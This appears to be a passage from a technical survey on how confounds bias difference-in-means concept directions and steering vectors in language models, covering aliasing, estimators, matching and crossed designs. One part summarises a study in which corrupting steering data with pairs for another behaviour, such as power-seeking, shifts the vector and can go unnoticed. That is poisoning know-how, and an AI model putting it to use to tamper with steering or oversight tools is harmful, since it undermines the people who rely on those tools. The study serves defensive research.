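*On the role of the design phase in a linear regression* (2025) derives a formula of this kind for regressions in general. The bias is the sum, over all values of the covariates, of the regression model's error times the difference between the two groups' distributions at that value. The difference in means corresponds to a regression without covariates. If the confound is either 0 or 1 and the effects add, the sum reduces to $Dc$.

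The direction can be biased even when the two groups have the same average length. Suppose every praising text has 100 words, while half of the complaints have 50 words and half have 150, so both groups average 100. Suppose also that one entry of the activation, in texts without praise, is 0 at 50 words, 1 at 100 words and 4 at 150 words. The bias in this entry is then 1 − (0 + 4)/2 = −1. Equal mean lengths rule out a length confound only if the activations change linearly with length.

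Averaging over tokens can also introduce an imbalance. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* pools the tokens of all responses before averaging, which gives long responses more weight. $D$ is then a difference between shares of tokens. If half the texts in each group are about restaurants, but restaurant praise is 300 tokens long and every other kind of text is 100, restaurants account for 75% of the tokens of praise and 50% of the tokens of complaint. $D$ is therefore 0.25, even though the corpus is balanced by number of texts.

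Concept and confound *interact* if the effect of one depends on the other. Praise for a restaurant may bring in flavours and dishes, which praise for a railway does not. We can add a term for this:

$$h = h_0 + T\,a + C\,c + TC\,g + \varepsilon.$$

Praise now has the effect $a$ in a railway text and $a + g$ in a restaurant text. The difference in means becomes

$$\delta = (a + \pi_1 g) + D\,c.$$

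The part in brackets is the average effect of praise among the praising texts, 90% of which are about restaurants. If $g$ = (0, 1) and $a$, $c$ and the corpus are unchanged, the difference in means is (1, 2.5). A researcher who wants the effect in texts like the praising ones should get (1, 0.9), so the error is (0, 1.6), as before. One who wants the average effect over the whole corpus, which is half restaurants and half railways, should get (1, 0.5), so the error is (0, 2).

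Balancing topics across the two groups removes the confounding error, but the effect of praise still depends on the topic. Praise has the effect (1, 0) in texts about railways and (1, 1) in texts about restaurants. If half of each group is about restaurants, the difference in means is (1, 0.5), which is the correct average for the whole corpus but not the effect in any single text. If the two effects differ enough, reporting two directions is more informative than reporting one.

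### Splitting the direction by the confound

All the formulas above require an estimand or a model of how the activations arise. A different split uses only quantities computable from labelled data. It starts from the covariance between the activation and the concept label. If a share $p$ of the texts has the concept, this covariance is $p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference in means.

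He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, apply the law of total covariance to it. They work with medical images and a method for erasing an attribute from their representations, which a later section discusses. Let $q$ be the share of texts with the confound, and let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ be the shares of texts with the concept among those with and without the confound. Let $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_0$ be the mean activations with and without the confound. Finally, let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the covariances between activation and concept label within these two groups. Then

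$$p(1-p)\,\delta = (1-q)\,s_0 + q\,s_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\bar h_1 - \bar h_0).$$

The terms with $s_0$ and $s_1$ come from comparing texts on the same topic. The last term comes from comparing the two topics.

In the sentiment corpus, the last term, which compares topics, contains most of the effect of praise as well as the bias, so the terms can't be read as separate measures of "effect" and "bias". Without the interaction, the concept label has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within each topic, so $s_0$ and $s_1$ both equal $0.09a$. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ = 0.25 gives $0.36a$. The average restaurant text differs from the average railway text by $0.8a + c$, since restaurant texts also contain more praise, and this makes the last term $0.64a + 0.8c$ after the same division. The two parts add up to $a + 0.8c$. Discarding the last term would leave a vector that points in the right direction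 but has only 36% of the right length.

The decomposition shows how much of the direction comes from comparing examples within the same topic. In this symmetrical corpus, the within-topic part is $(1-D^2)\,a$, which shrinks to $0.19a$ when the imbalance $D$ is 0.9 and to about $0.02a$ when it is 0.99.

Strong imbalances of this kind occur in real data. Doctors insert chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two often appear together in X-rays. Of the 19,237 chest X-rays that He and colleagues use, 1,423 show a chest tube, 3,196 show a collapsed lung, and 1,253 show both. A collapsed lung is visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, an imbalance of 0.77. A difference-in-means direction for chest tubes would include about three quarters of the effect of a collapsed lung.

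The imbalance is smaller for a collapsed-lung direction than for a tube direction. Tubes appear in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and 1% of the rest, so a direction for collapsed lungs would include only 0.38 times the effect of a tube. The same association between two properties can therefore confound one direction more than the other.

### Perfect aliasing

In the original sentiment corpus, all the praise is for restaurants and all the complaints are about railways, so $D$ is 1 and there is no overlap between the topics of the two classes. The difference in means is $a + c$, which is (1, 2) with the numbers used here. The within-topic part of the decomposition is zero because the concept label never varies within a topic.

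It is impossible to tell from these texts alone how much of (1, 2) is due to praise. Praise might contribute (1, 0) and the topic (0, 2), but the vector would be the same if the model ignored topics and praise contributed all of it, or if the model had no representation of praise and the topic contributed all of it. When $D$ is below 1, the few exceptional texts make it possible in principle to separate the two effects, but there are no such texts when $D$ = 1.

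Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses the term *perfect aliasing* for two candidate labels that agree on every fitting example. The term comes from work on truth probes, where the true answer was also the answer the task prescribed in every fitting example; the section on honesty directions describes what happened when the two differed. The fit can have a single, stable solution, but as Jayabahu points out, the meaning of the fitted direction is ambiguous. In the difference-in-means case, "praise" and "restaurant" select the same 500 texts, so a researcher looking for a sentiment direction and another looking for a topic direction will do the same subtraction and get the same vector.

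The usual quality checks can't distinguish a sentiment direction from a restaurant direction. The vector may be almost identical when computed from two halves of the corpus, and it may separate new texts from the same two sources without error, whichever of the two it represents.

Separating the effect of praise from the effect of topic requires further assumptions or texts on which the two labels differ. In the additive model, one of the two missing kinds of text is enough. For instance, comparing praise of railways with the existing complaints about railways gives $a$. If praise and topic interact, this comparison gives the effect of praise only in railway texts, and a researcher who also wants the effect in restaurant texts needs complaints about restaurants too.

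Aliasing is easy to miss when the second label is something the model does rather than a property of the texts. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" to everything. This was correct for the step from "Alice is a friend of Bob" to "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong for the step from "Alice is married to Bob" to "Alice is married to Alice". To repair the model's reasoning, they subtracted the mean activation over failures from the mean over successes. But for contradictions, success was almost perfectly confounded with answering "contradiction", and failure with answering "entailment".

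When Yuan and Vlachos added the resulting vector only on problems whose correct answer was "contradiction", accuracy rose to 100%. When they added it on problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" where there was none. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding the vector had the same effect as raising the probability of one answer. They expect the same confound in any two-way classification task where a model's failures fall mostly in one class.

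## Do more data or a different estimator remove the bias?

Collecting more texts from the same sources makes the direction more repeatable but does not change the bias from a confound. Replacing the difference in means with a more elaborate estimator can reduce that bias in some corpora, but can also increase it.

### Sampling error and bias

A computed direction $d$ misses the estimand $\tau$ for two reasons. Sampling error is the gap between $d$ and $\delta$, the vector that $d$ approaches as the corpus grows. Bias is the gap between $\delta$ and $\tau$, which for an additive confound is $Dc$. Averaged over possible samples, the squared distance from the estimand is

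$$\mathbb{E}\,\|d-\tau\|^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)}{n_+} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)}{n_-} + \|\delta-\tau\|^2.$$

Here $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the activations within the two groups, and the trace sums the variances of all activation entries. The last term does not depend on the number of texts.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyze the case in which the concept examples stay fixed and a researcher draws $N$ comparison examples at random. They prove that the total variance of the mean difference is then $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)/N$, so doubling $N$ halves it. The variance of trained linear classifiers also falls as $1/N$, both in theory and in experiments on images, tables and text. For a given amount of computing, the mean difference varied least.

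In the sentiment corpus from the previous section, praise has the effect $a$ = (1, 0), the restaurant topic has the effect $c$ = (0, 2), and the difference in means is (1, 1.6). Suppose each entry also has independent noise with variance 0.04. Within each group, the mix of topics adds 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 to the variance of the second entry, so the total variance across both entries is 0.44.

| Texts per group | Typical sampling error | Length of the bias |
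|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 1.6 |

With 5,000 texts per group, the direction is almost exactly (1, 1.6), and its cosine similarity with the effect of praise is still 0.53. A confidence interval would be very narrow but centred on the wrong vector.

Wenkmann and Garreau studied only stability. They cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found low cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept from different datasets. If the datasets have different confounds, larger samples will not make such vectors converge.

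### What convergence and agreement predict

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly directions stabilize as pairs are added, using 36 datasets about assistant behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs of answers and compared it with directions from random subsets of those pairs. Most reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These similarities are slightly inflated because the reference direction was computed from data that includes the subsets.

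Braun also compared the activation difference within each pair to the overall direction. In datasets where these differences were more closely aligned, steering had larger effects and fewer test questions showed the opposite of the intended effect. This makes sense because no single vector fits most of the differences if they point in many different directions. Faster convergence and clearer separation of the two groups along the direction were also associated with better steering.

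Agreement therefore helps predict whether a vector will steer, but it is little help in detecting confounding, and a confound that occurs in every pair raises it. Suppose the concept shifts activations by a vector of length 1, and the pairs also differ in random ways, spread over many dimensions, with an average squared length of 1. The difference within a typical pair then has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the mean difference. Now suppose every positive text is also about a restaurant and every negative one about a railway, which increases the length of the common shift to $\sqrt{5}$. The similarity rises to about 0.91, and the direction also converges faster.

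Even if the estimated direction converges on one set of prompts, another set may give a different direction. The same problem arises with evaluation awareness. Braun tried seven kinds of prompt for the same behaviours and got distinct directions, which steered about equally well.

### How other estimators respond to the confound

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the mean difference is the best single vector to add to the activations of all negative texts if the goal is to minimize their average squared distance to their positive partners. But if the partners also differ in topic, the vector that minimizes this distance includes the topic difference. For example, if the negative texts are railway complaints and the positive texts are restaurant praise, the mean difference is optimal for changing both topic and sentiment, when the researcher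 wanted to change only sentiment.

Im and Li also compared steering methods on two-option questions about seven behaviours. Accuracy averaged 75% with the mean difference, 57% with the weights of a trained classifier, and 53% with the first principal component of the paired differences. Training and test questions came from the same datasets, so the comparison can't measure how much confound each vector contained.

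The *first principal component* is the direction along which the paired differences vary most. The standard calculation first subtracts the mean of these differences, which is the difference in means itself. Suppose we pair each praising text in the sentiment corpus with a random complaint. Praise has the same effect in every pair, so it adds nothing to the variance, but the topic differs in only some pairs. The first component is therefore (0, 1), which represents only topic. Something similar may happen in practice. In Im and Li's data on corrigibility, the positive and negative activations differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the first principal component.

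*Linear discriminant analysis* multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$:

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\delta.$$

This gives less weight to whatever varies a lot among texts with the same label. If the noise in the sentiment corpus has variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry, the result is

$$w = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2},\; \frac{1.6}{0.36+\sigma^2}\right).$$

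With a noise variance of 0.04, $w$ is (25, 4), and its cosine similarity with the effect of praise is 0.99. With a noise variance of 1, $w$ is about (1, 1.18), and the similarity is 0.65.

The improvement comes from the 100 texts that go against the trend, the praise of railways and the complaints about restaurants. They make the second entry vary within each group. When there is little noise, the second entry's within-group variance is much larger than the first's (0.40 against 0.04), so the discriminant gives the second entry little weight. When the noise variance is 1, the two entries have similar variances (1 and 1.36), so the discriminant stays close to the mean difference. Under perfect aliasing, no text goes against the trend, so the topic never varies within a group. The second entry loses the 0.36 of variance that came from topic, and the discriminant points along (1, 2), as the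 mean difference does, whatever the noise.

| Cosine similarity with the effect of praise | Noise variance 0.04 | Noise variance 1 | Perfect aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| First principal component of paired differences | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Linear discriminant | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

For real activations with 2,304 entries and a sample of 1,000 texts, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal, which affects the direction in the same way as extra noise. In the example, adding 0.96 would lower the similarity from 0.99 to 0.65.

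Logistic regression can also learn from the exceptional texts, and with little noise and enough data it comes close to the effect of praise in this corpus. But Im and Li show that the first training step from zero weights goes roughly in the direction of the mean difference. If the researcher stops early or penalises large weights heavily, the result stays near that direction and keeps the confound.

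### Predicting a label and describing a shift

The discriminant did so well partly because praise and topic had perpendicular effects. Suppose praise also raises the second entry, so that $a$ = (1, 1). The mean difference is now (1, 2.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with $a$. As the noise shrinks, the discriminant approaches (1, 0), which has a similarity of only 0.71. It detects praise very well because the first entry responds to praise and doesn't depend on the topic, but it leaves out the effect on the second entry, which is half of what praise does to the activation.

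*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) makes this distinction between *filters*, the weights that best extract a signal from the measurements, and *patterns*, which describe how the signal shows up in the measurements. In one example, the first sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records the heartbeat alone. The filter (1, −1) recovers the brain signal by subtraction. The pattern is (1, 0) because the brain signal never reaches the second sensor, so a surgeon who used the filter to locate the signal could operate in the wrong place.

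In another of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), so it gives twice as much weight to the channel with no information about the condition. The mean difference, (3, 0), is the correct pattern. The discriminant, which was nearly right in the low-noise sentiment corpus, is badly wrong here even though this example has no confound.

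Haufe and colleagues turn a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the data. For the discriminant, the result is a multiple of the mean difference. In the sentiment corpus, this would turn (25, 4) into a multiple of (1, 1.6) and bring the confound back.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to concept vectors in image classifiers. They show that the pattern for a yes-or-no label is the difference in means. They also added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, so they could find a feature's true direction by comparing the same image with and without it. In one network, the mean difference aligned better with this direction than the classifier weights did at every layer tested, although the weights separated the two groups better.

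Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to retrain networks that had come to rely on the timestamp. In one network, retraining with the mean difference reduced the share of the decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp from 0.62 to 0.26. Retraining with classifier weights reduced it to 0.54 at best. In two other networks, the choice of vector made little difference. They also prove that noise does not bias the pattern if it is independent of the concept label. The proof does not cover confounds, because a confound is associated with the label.

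A filter is usually better for reading a concept. The low-noise discriminant (25, 4) gives praise of a railway an average score of 25 and a complaint about a restaurant 8, whereas the mean difference scored the complaint higher. The same advantage may explain why logistic regression detected concepts such as authorization and causation in cases where the difference in means failed.

Steering calls for a pattern, because the aim is to move the activation as the concept would move it. The mean difference is the natural candidate, but only after the researcher has dealt with the confound, either in the data or by a later correction such as projecting it out. Its practical advantage over probe weights may be smaller than in Im and Li's tests. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tested six behaviours on a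 newer Llama model with 50 prompts each. On average, steering with the mean difference raised the share of desired answers by about 20 percentage points, and steering with probe weights raised it by about 17.

Zhao and colleagues propose first cleaning the activations with a sparse autoencoder. They keep only the features whose averages differ most between the two groups and treat the rest as noise. This helped on most of the behaviours, but it would not remove a strong confound. In the sentiment corpus, the groups differ by 1.6 in the topic entry and by 1 in the praise entry, so a rule that kept only the larger difference would keep the topic and discard the praise.

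### Robust averages

Another statistical remedy for bad data is to use averages that resist outliers. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested this by corrupting some of the data pairs used to compute steering vectors for six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth, in three models. Steering mostly still worked when they corrupted up to 10–20% of the pairs. Above that level, the effect depended on the kind of corruption.

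Simple averaging explains most of the pattern. If a share $\epsilon$ of the pairs have their labels swapped, each swapped pair contributes $-\delta$ on average, and the expected direction is $(1-2\epsilon)\,\delta$. With 20% swapped, the vector keeps its direction and 60% of its length. If random strings of characters replace the same share of pairs, they contribute roughly nothing, and the vector shrinks to $(1-\epsilon)\,\delta$. As this predicts, Anderson and colleagues found that the vector got shorter but its angle hardly changed. Adjusting the steering strength can largely make up for the lost length.

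Coordinated corruption, which replaces some of the pairs with pairs for another behaviour, is worse. If that behaviour has the mean difference $\delta'$, the expected direction is $(1-\epsilon)\,\delta + \epsilon\,\delta'$, which turns towards $\delta'$ much as a confounded direction turns towards $c$. For one pair of behaviours in the study, the directions have a cosine similarity of −0.67. If they were equally long, replacing 30% of the data would give a vector that still has a similarity of 0.91 with the intended direction, but its component along that direction would be half as long. In most cases, the corrupted vector also promoted the injected behaviour. The main effect often changed little, so such an addition could go unnoticed, according to the study.

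Raising the number of training pairs from 800 to about 8,000 made the results less variable but did not remove the effect of the corruption.

Most robust averages did hardly better than the ordinary mean. The exception was a method by Lee and Valiant, which finds the central part of the data and gives points less weight the further they lie outside it. It largely undid random and mislabelled corruption up to about 30%, and it helped when the injected behaviour pointed roughly opposite to the target behaviour. It was unreliable when the two behaviours were similar. With power-seeking pairs mixed into the wealth-seeking data, the method gave less weight to the genuine pairs and produced a direction closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did.

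Robust averages handle a typical confound even worse, because it affects most of the texts. In the sentiment corpus, the outliers are the 100 texts that go against the trend. A robust average that ignored them would raise the imbalance from 0.8 to 1, turning a strong confound into perfect aliasing.

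## Can matched or crossed datasets prevent confounding?

In the sentiment corpus, matching keeps the 100 texts that go against the trend and discards most of the others, which is the opposite of what a robust average does.

### Exact matching

A *matched pair* is two texts meant to differ only in the concept. To find such pairs in an existing corpus, a researcher lists the properties that might confound the comparison, then pairs each text that has the concept with one that lacks it but matches on every listed property.

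Topic is the only listed property, so the researcher sorts the 1,000 texts by topic and pairs praising texts with complaints on the same topic. The 450 texts praising restaurants and the 50 complaints about them make 50 pairs, with 400 praising texts left over. The railway texts also make 50 pairs, with 400 complaints left over. The researcher discards the 800 leftover texts, subtracts the complaint's activation from the praising text's activation in each pair, and averages the 100 differences. Ignoring noise, a restaurant pair gives (1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0), and a railway pair gives (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0). The average is (1, 0), which is the effect of praise, $a$.

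Discarding texts removes the confound because it leaves both groups with 50 restaurant texts and 50 railway texts, which makes the imbalance $D$ zero. Pairing alone does not remove it. The average of paired differences always equals the difference between the two group averages, so pairing all 1,000 texts at random would give (1, 1.6) again.

Matching that discards 80% of a corpus need not increase the sampling error. With a noise variance of 0.04 in each entry, the typical error is 0.04 both before and after matching, because removing the variance due to topic offsets the smaller sample. With a noise variance of 1, however, the error doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) likewise finds that matching often reduces precision only slightly, partly because similar groups are easier to compare.

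If praise has different effects in the two topics, the 100 pairs give its average effect over an equal mix of the two. A researcher who wants the effect among the praising texts, 90% of which are about restaurants, can match all 500 of them by using each restaurant complaint nine times. Stuart advises tracking such reuse, since the estimate may depend heavily on a few texts.

If the concept and a confounder always vary together (perfect aliasing), the dataset contains no matched pairs. Matching therefore exposes the problem, which is an advantage over plain subtraction, because subtraction returns a vector even when the data can't separate the concept from the confounder.

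### Matching on many properties

Exact matching yields few pairs when the list of properties is long. Stuart cites a 1947 study with groups of 671 and 523 people, in which only 23 pairs agreed on six categorical variables. Even ten yes-or-no properties of a text have 1,024 combinations.

*Nearest-neighbour matching* pairs texts whose properties are similar but not necessarily identical. It needs a measure of distance, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each property varies and how the properties are correlated. This distance works well for fewer than about eight properties. With more, researchers often match on the propensity score, the probability that a text has the concept label given its measured confounds. This score is also used for weighting in the next section. Researchers can also set a maximum distance, called a caliper, and drop any text with no match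 within it.

Similar pairs can still leave the groups unbalanced, so the researcher has to check. The usual measure is the standardised difference, which is the difference between the groups' means for a property, divided by that property's standard deviation among the texts with the concept. Stuart reports a rule of thumb that the standardised difference should be below 0.25 and the ratio of the two variances should be between 0.5 and 2. The earlier example, in which every praising text had 100 words and the complaints had 50 or 150, fails the second condition because the ratio of variances is zero, even though the means are equal.

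For concept directions, a threshold of 0.25 on the standardised difference can be too lenient. If 55% of the praising texts and 45% of the complaints are about restaurants, the standardised difference is 0.20, which passes. Under the bias formula, this imbalance can still turn the direction by 45 degrees if the model represents the topic strongly enough. Significance tests are a worse check for balance, because discarding texts at random makes an imbalance less significant without making it smaller.

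Stuart also says that researchers should choose matches without looking at the outcome. They may redo the matching until the balance is good, but not until the direction steers well. Another of Stuart's rules is that they should not match on possible consequences of the concept, such as the length of a lie.

Matching balances only what someone has measured, plus whatever is correlated with it.

### Writing and rewriting pairs

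Researchers can also write the pairs themselves. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) puts 100 subjects into a template to get pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In both cases, the subject and sentence structure are the same within each pair, so they cancel. But every happy sentence in the template ends in "happy", so the emotion is completely confounded with that word. Adding synonyms would help with this, while adding more subjects would not. The last word varies in the truth pairs, but false endings may be harder to predict than true ones, which would confound truth with predictability.

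Templates suit simple concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) evaluates its method on 27 of them, including verb forms such as "accept" and "accepts", and notes how hard it is to write natural sentences that differ in a single concept. For broader concepts, researchers usually have a language model write the examples. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a model writes an answer that shows a concept, then an opposite answer that keeps the same length and structure and changes as few words as possible. *From Stories to Features* (2026) generated about two million stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites for roughly $500. It defines each direction by the pair rather than by the concept alone.

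A model can also rewrite existing texts. If it turns a real complaint about a railway into praise, both versions are about the same railway, but the rewrite may be longer, more fluent or different in tone.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured this kind of confounding in reward models, which score responses to predict what people will prefer. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to change whether they began with a vowel. The first letter should have almost no effect on the score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore made an initial vowel seem to lower the score, and this apparent effect grew as typos were added.

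Their solution is to rewrite every text twice and compare the first rewrite with the second, which restores the original label. Suppose incidental features such as typos contribute $m_1$ to the activations of the original positive texts, $m_0$ to those of the original negative texts, and $m_r$ to those of all rewrites. An original positive text minus its rewrite gives $a + m_1 - m_r$ on average. A rewritten negative text minus its original gives $a + m_r - m_0$. If half of the texts start out positive, the overall average is

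$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}(m_1 - m_0).$$

A single rewrite removes only half of the original confound. If the researcher rewrites only the positive texts, the direction also contains the difference between human and machine prose. Rewriting both the positive and negative texts cancels this difference, giving $a + m_r - m_r = a$, where $a$ is the concept's contribution and $m_r$ is the contribution of machine rewriting.

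In the vowel experiment, this double rewriting kept the estimated effect near zero regardless of the number of typos. Reber and colleagues worked with scores, but the same algebra applies to each entry of an activation. Both cases assume that effects add and that the rewriter leaves the same incidental features whichever way it changes the concept.

Politeness probably violates the second assumption, since making a request polite usually adds words. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo reverse the politeness of user prompts and reports a cosine similarity of 0.932 between originals and rewrites, but notes that length may change. A high similarity is weak evidence against confounding because a small change that occurs in every pair remains in full after averaging, even though larger random changes cancel.

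A better check is to compute the average difference within pairs for each property that might have changed, such as length, punctuation, hedging, and fluency, which can be measured by the probability a language model assigns to the text. Another is to compare the originals with their second rewrites, which have the same label. Reber and colleagues found that the two scored differently, so the rewriting had changed more than the intended attribute. With activations, the difference between the two means is a vector that estimates the side effects of rewriting, and a researcher can check how closely the concept direction aligns with it. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) also recommends having people check the rewrites.

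Editing a dataset to fix one mismatch can create another. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes how researchers cut training answers with a median length of 1,076 characters to match rewritten answers with a median of 143. The cuts also removed hedges, clarifying questions and lists, so the experiment could not separate the effect of length from the effect of style.

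### Matching on the activations

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* pairs activations instead of texts. It matches each token in a positive response to the negative token in the same batch whose activation has the highest cosine similarity, and the same negative token can be matched more than once. It then trains a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired activations to split them into 16 component vectors.

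The rationale is that an activation reflects both the token and its context, so subtracting a similar activation should cancel the token and leave the context. Researchers don't need to list the confounds. For example, a text praising a restaurant will probably be paired with a complaint about a restaurant, because both activations reflect the topic.

But this method matches on the activation, which is the outcome and has already been changed by the concept. The nearest negative activation therefore tends to be the one most like an activation with the concept. Suppose every praising text has the activation (1, 1), while half the complaints are mild, with activation (0.5, 0), and half are harsh, with activation (−0.5, 0). The effect of praise is (1, 1). Every praising text is closest to a mild complaint, so matching gives (0.5, 1), which is too short and points in a slightly wrong direction.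 The method also can't supply comparisons missing from the data. For example, one of the paper's datasets contrasts answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions, few of which are likely to be about medicine.

The components steered more consistently than the plain difference in means. A judge model named the main concept that steering introduced into each of 128 responses, and the score was the average similarity of these names. The difference in means scored between 0.14 and 0.50, and the components averaged between 0.29 and 0.55. The components' average was higher in seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. The components had specific meanings, such as cell signalling or medical treatment. The direction for unsafe responses also contained components for rejecting requests.

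Part of the improvement came from filtering out components that were hard to interpret. When individual paired differences were chosen at random and filtered in the same way, they beat the difference in means in five of the seven combinations where any passed the filter. Replacing the autoencoder with a standard matrix decomposition gave similar scores. Both comparisons kept the nearest-neighbour pairing, so they don't show how much the pairing contributed.

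A confound can also produce consistent steering. The difference in means got its highest score, 0.50, where the "unsafe" direction had narrowed to the topic of cyberattacks.

### Crossed designs

A *crossed design* contains every combination of concept and confound. The sentiment corpus qualifies, although its four cells are lopsided. Without discarding any texts, a researcher can average the activations in each cell, compare praise with complaint within each topic, and give both comparisons equal weight:

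$$\tfrac12\big[(1,2)-(0,2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[(1,0)-(0,0)\big] = (1,0).$$

With a noise variance of 0.04, the sampling error is 0.03, slightly lower than with matching. The two small cells still account for 90% of the sampling variance, so any new texts should go in those cells.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, uses this design to separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct, since the two usually coincide. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters each answered 5,549 maths questions and 17,856 questions about which actor played a role, eight times per question. Lu kept questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, drew one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. A pair stayed in the dataset only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at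 most 0.3 for both answers. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief. Because each remaining question contributes one correct and one wrong answer, the correct and wrong answers are also matched exactly by question.

Let $o$ be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be 1 if the model endorses the answer and −1 if it rejects it. Apart from a part common to all answers, the model of the activations is

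$$h = o\,u + s\,v + os\,g + \varepsilon,$$

where $u$ belongs to correctness, $v$ to self-judgement, and $g$ to their interaction. The cells have these means, with the number of maths answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in brackets:

| | Model endorses | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $\mu_A = u+v+g$ (2,139) | $\mu_B = u-v-g$ (168) |
| Wrong | $\mu_C = -u+v-g$ (1,719) | $\mu_D = -u-v+g$ (588) |

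The main effect of correctness compares correct with wrong answers within each column, and the main effect of self-judgement compares endorsed with rejected answers within each row:

$$d_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\big] = \tfrac12\big[(2u+2g)+(2u-2g)\big] = 2u,$$

$$d_{\text{judge}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\big] = \tfrac12\big[(2v+2g)+(2v-2g)\big] = 2v.$$

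The interaction cancels in both. When the two contrasts are added, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$ cancel as well:

$$d_{\text{correct}} + d_{\text{judge}} = \mu_A - \mu_D = 2u + 2v.$$

The right-hand side subtracts wrong answers that the model rejects from correct answers that it endorses. These are the typical cases, and the contrast between them is the sum of both effects. The difference between all correct and all wrong answers contains a smaller share of the self-judgement effect. The cell counts give an imbalance between 0.10 and 0.51, depending on the model and subject.

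Lu then computed the directions from maths and tested them on films, and vice versa. These tests used only the two cells where correctness and self-judgement conflict. The plain correct-minus-wrong direction ranked wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. The separated self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The separated correctness direction also tended to rank the wrong answers higher, with AUROCs for correctness of only 0.17 to 0.44. Even on new questions from the same subject, it beat chance in just one of eight cases.

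If a direction still follows self-judgement after the design has removed it as a confound, this may be because the effects of correctness and self-judgement point partly the same way. Suppose correctness has the effect (1, 1) and self-judgement, meaning that the model endorses the answer, has the effect (3, 0). Scored along (1, 1), a correct but rejected answer gets 2 and a wrong but endorsed one gets 3. The vector is then an accurate estimate of the correctness effect but a bad detector of correctness. Lu's analysis of all four cells fits this explanation, since scores along the correctness direction rose with correctness but rose more with self-judgement.

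Confounding may also remain within the cells. If the model endorses correct answers with probability 0.99 and wrong ones with probability 0.8, both count as endorsed, but the correctness contrast still includes a difference in confidence. Lu measured self-judgement rather than assigning it, so the cells may differ in other ways too.

Lu checked one such difference, length, by matching the conflicting answers on token count. In one Llama test, the two groups had differed by 1.22 standard deviations. Matching removed this difference but kept only 37% of the answers. The gap between the AUROCs of the self-judgement and correctness directions grew from 0.14 to 0.42. In an OLMo test, the gap shrank from 0.33 to 0.20. It stayed positive in all eight tests.

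### Over-matching and unnatural cells

*Over-matching* is matching on a property that is part of the concept, which removes part of the effect. For the earlier researcher who wanted to detect requests for help with injuring people, violence was part of the concept and the correct effect was (3, 2). Matching harmful and harmless requests on violence would give this researcher (3, 0) instead. A balance check can't detect the mistake because the groups will look well balanced. The same question applies to matching on topic for the refusal directions discussed later.

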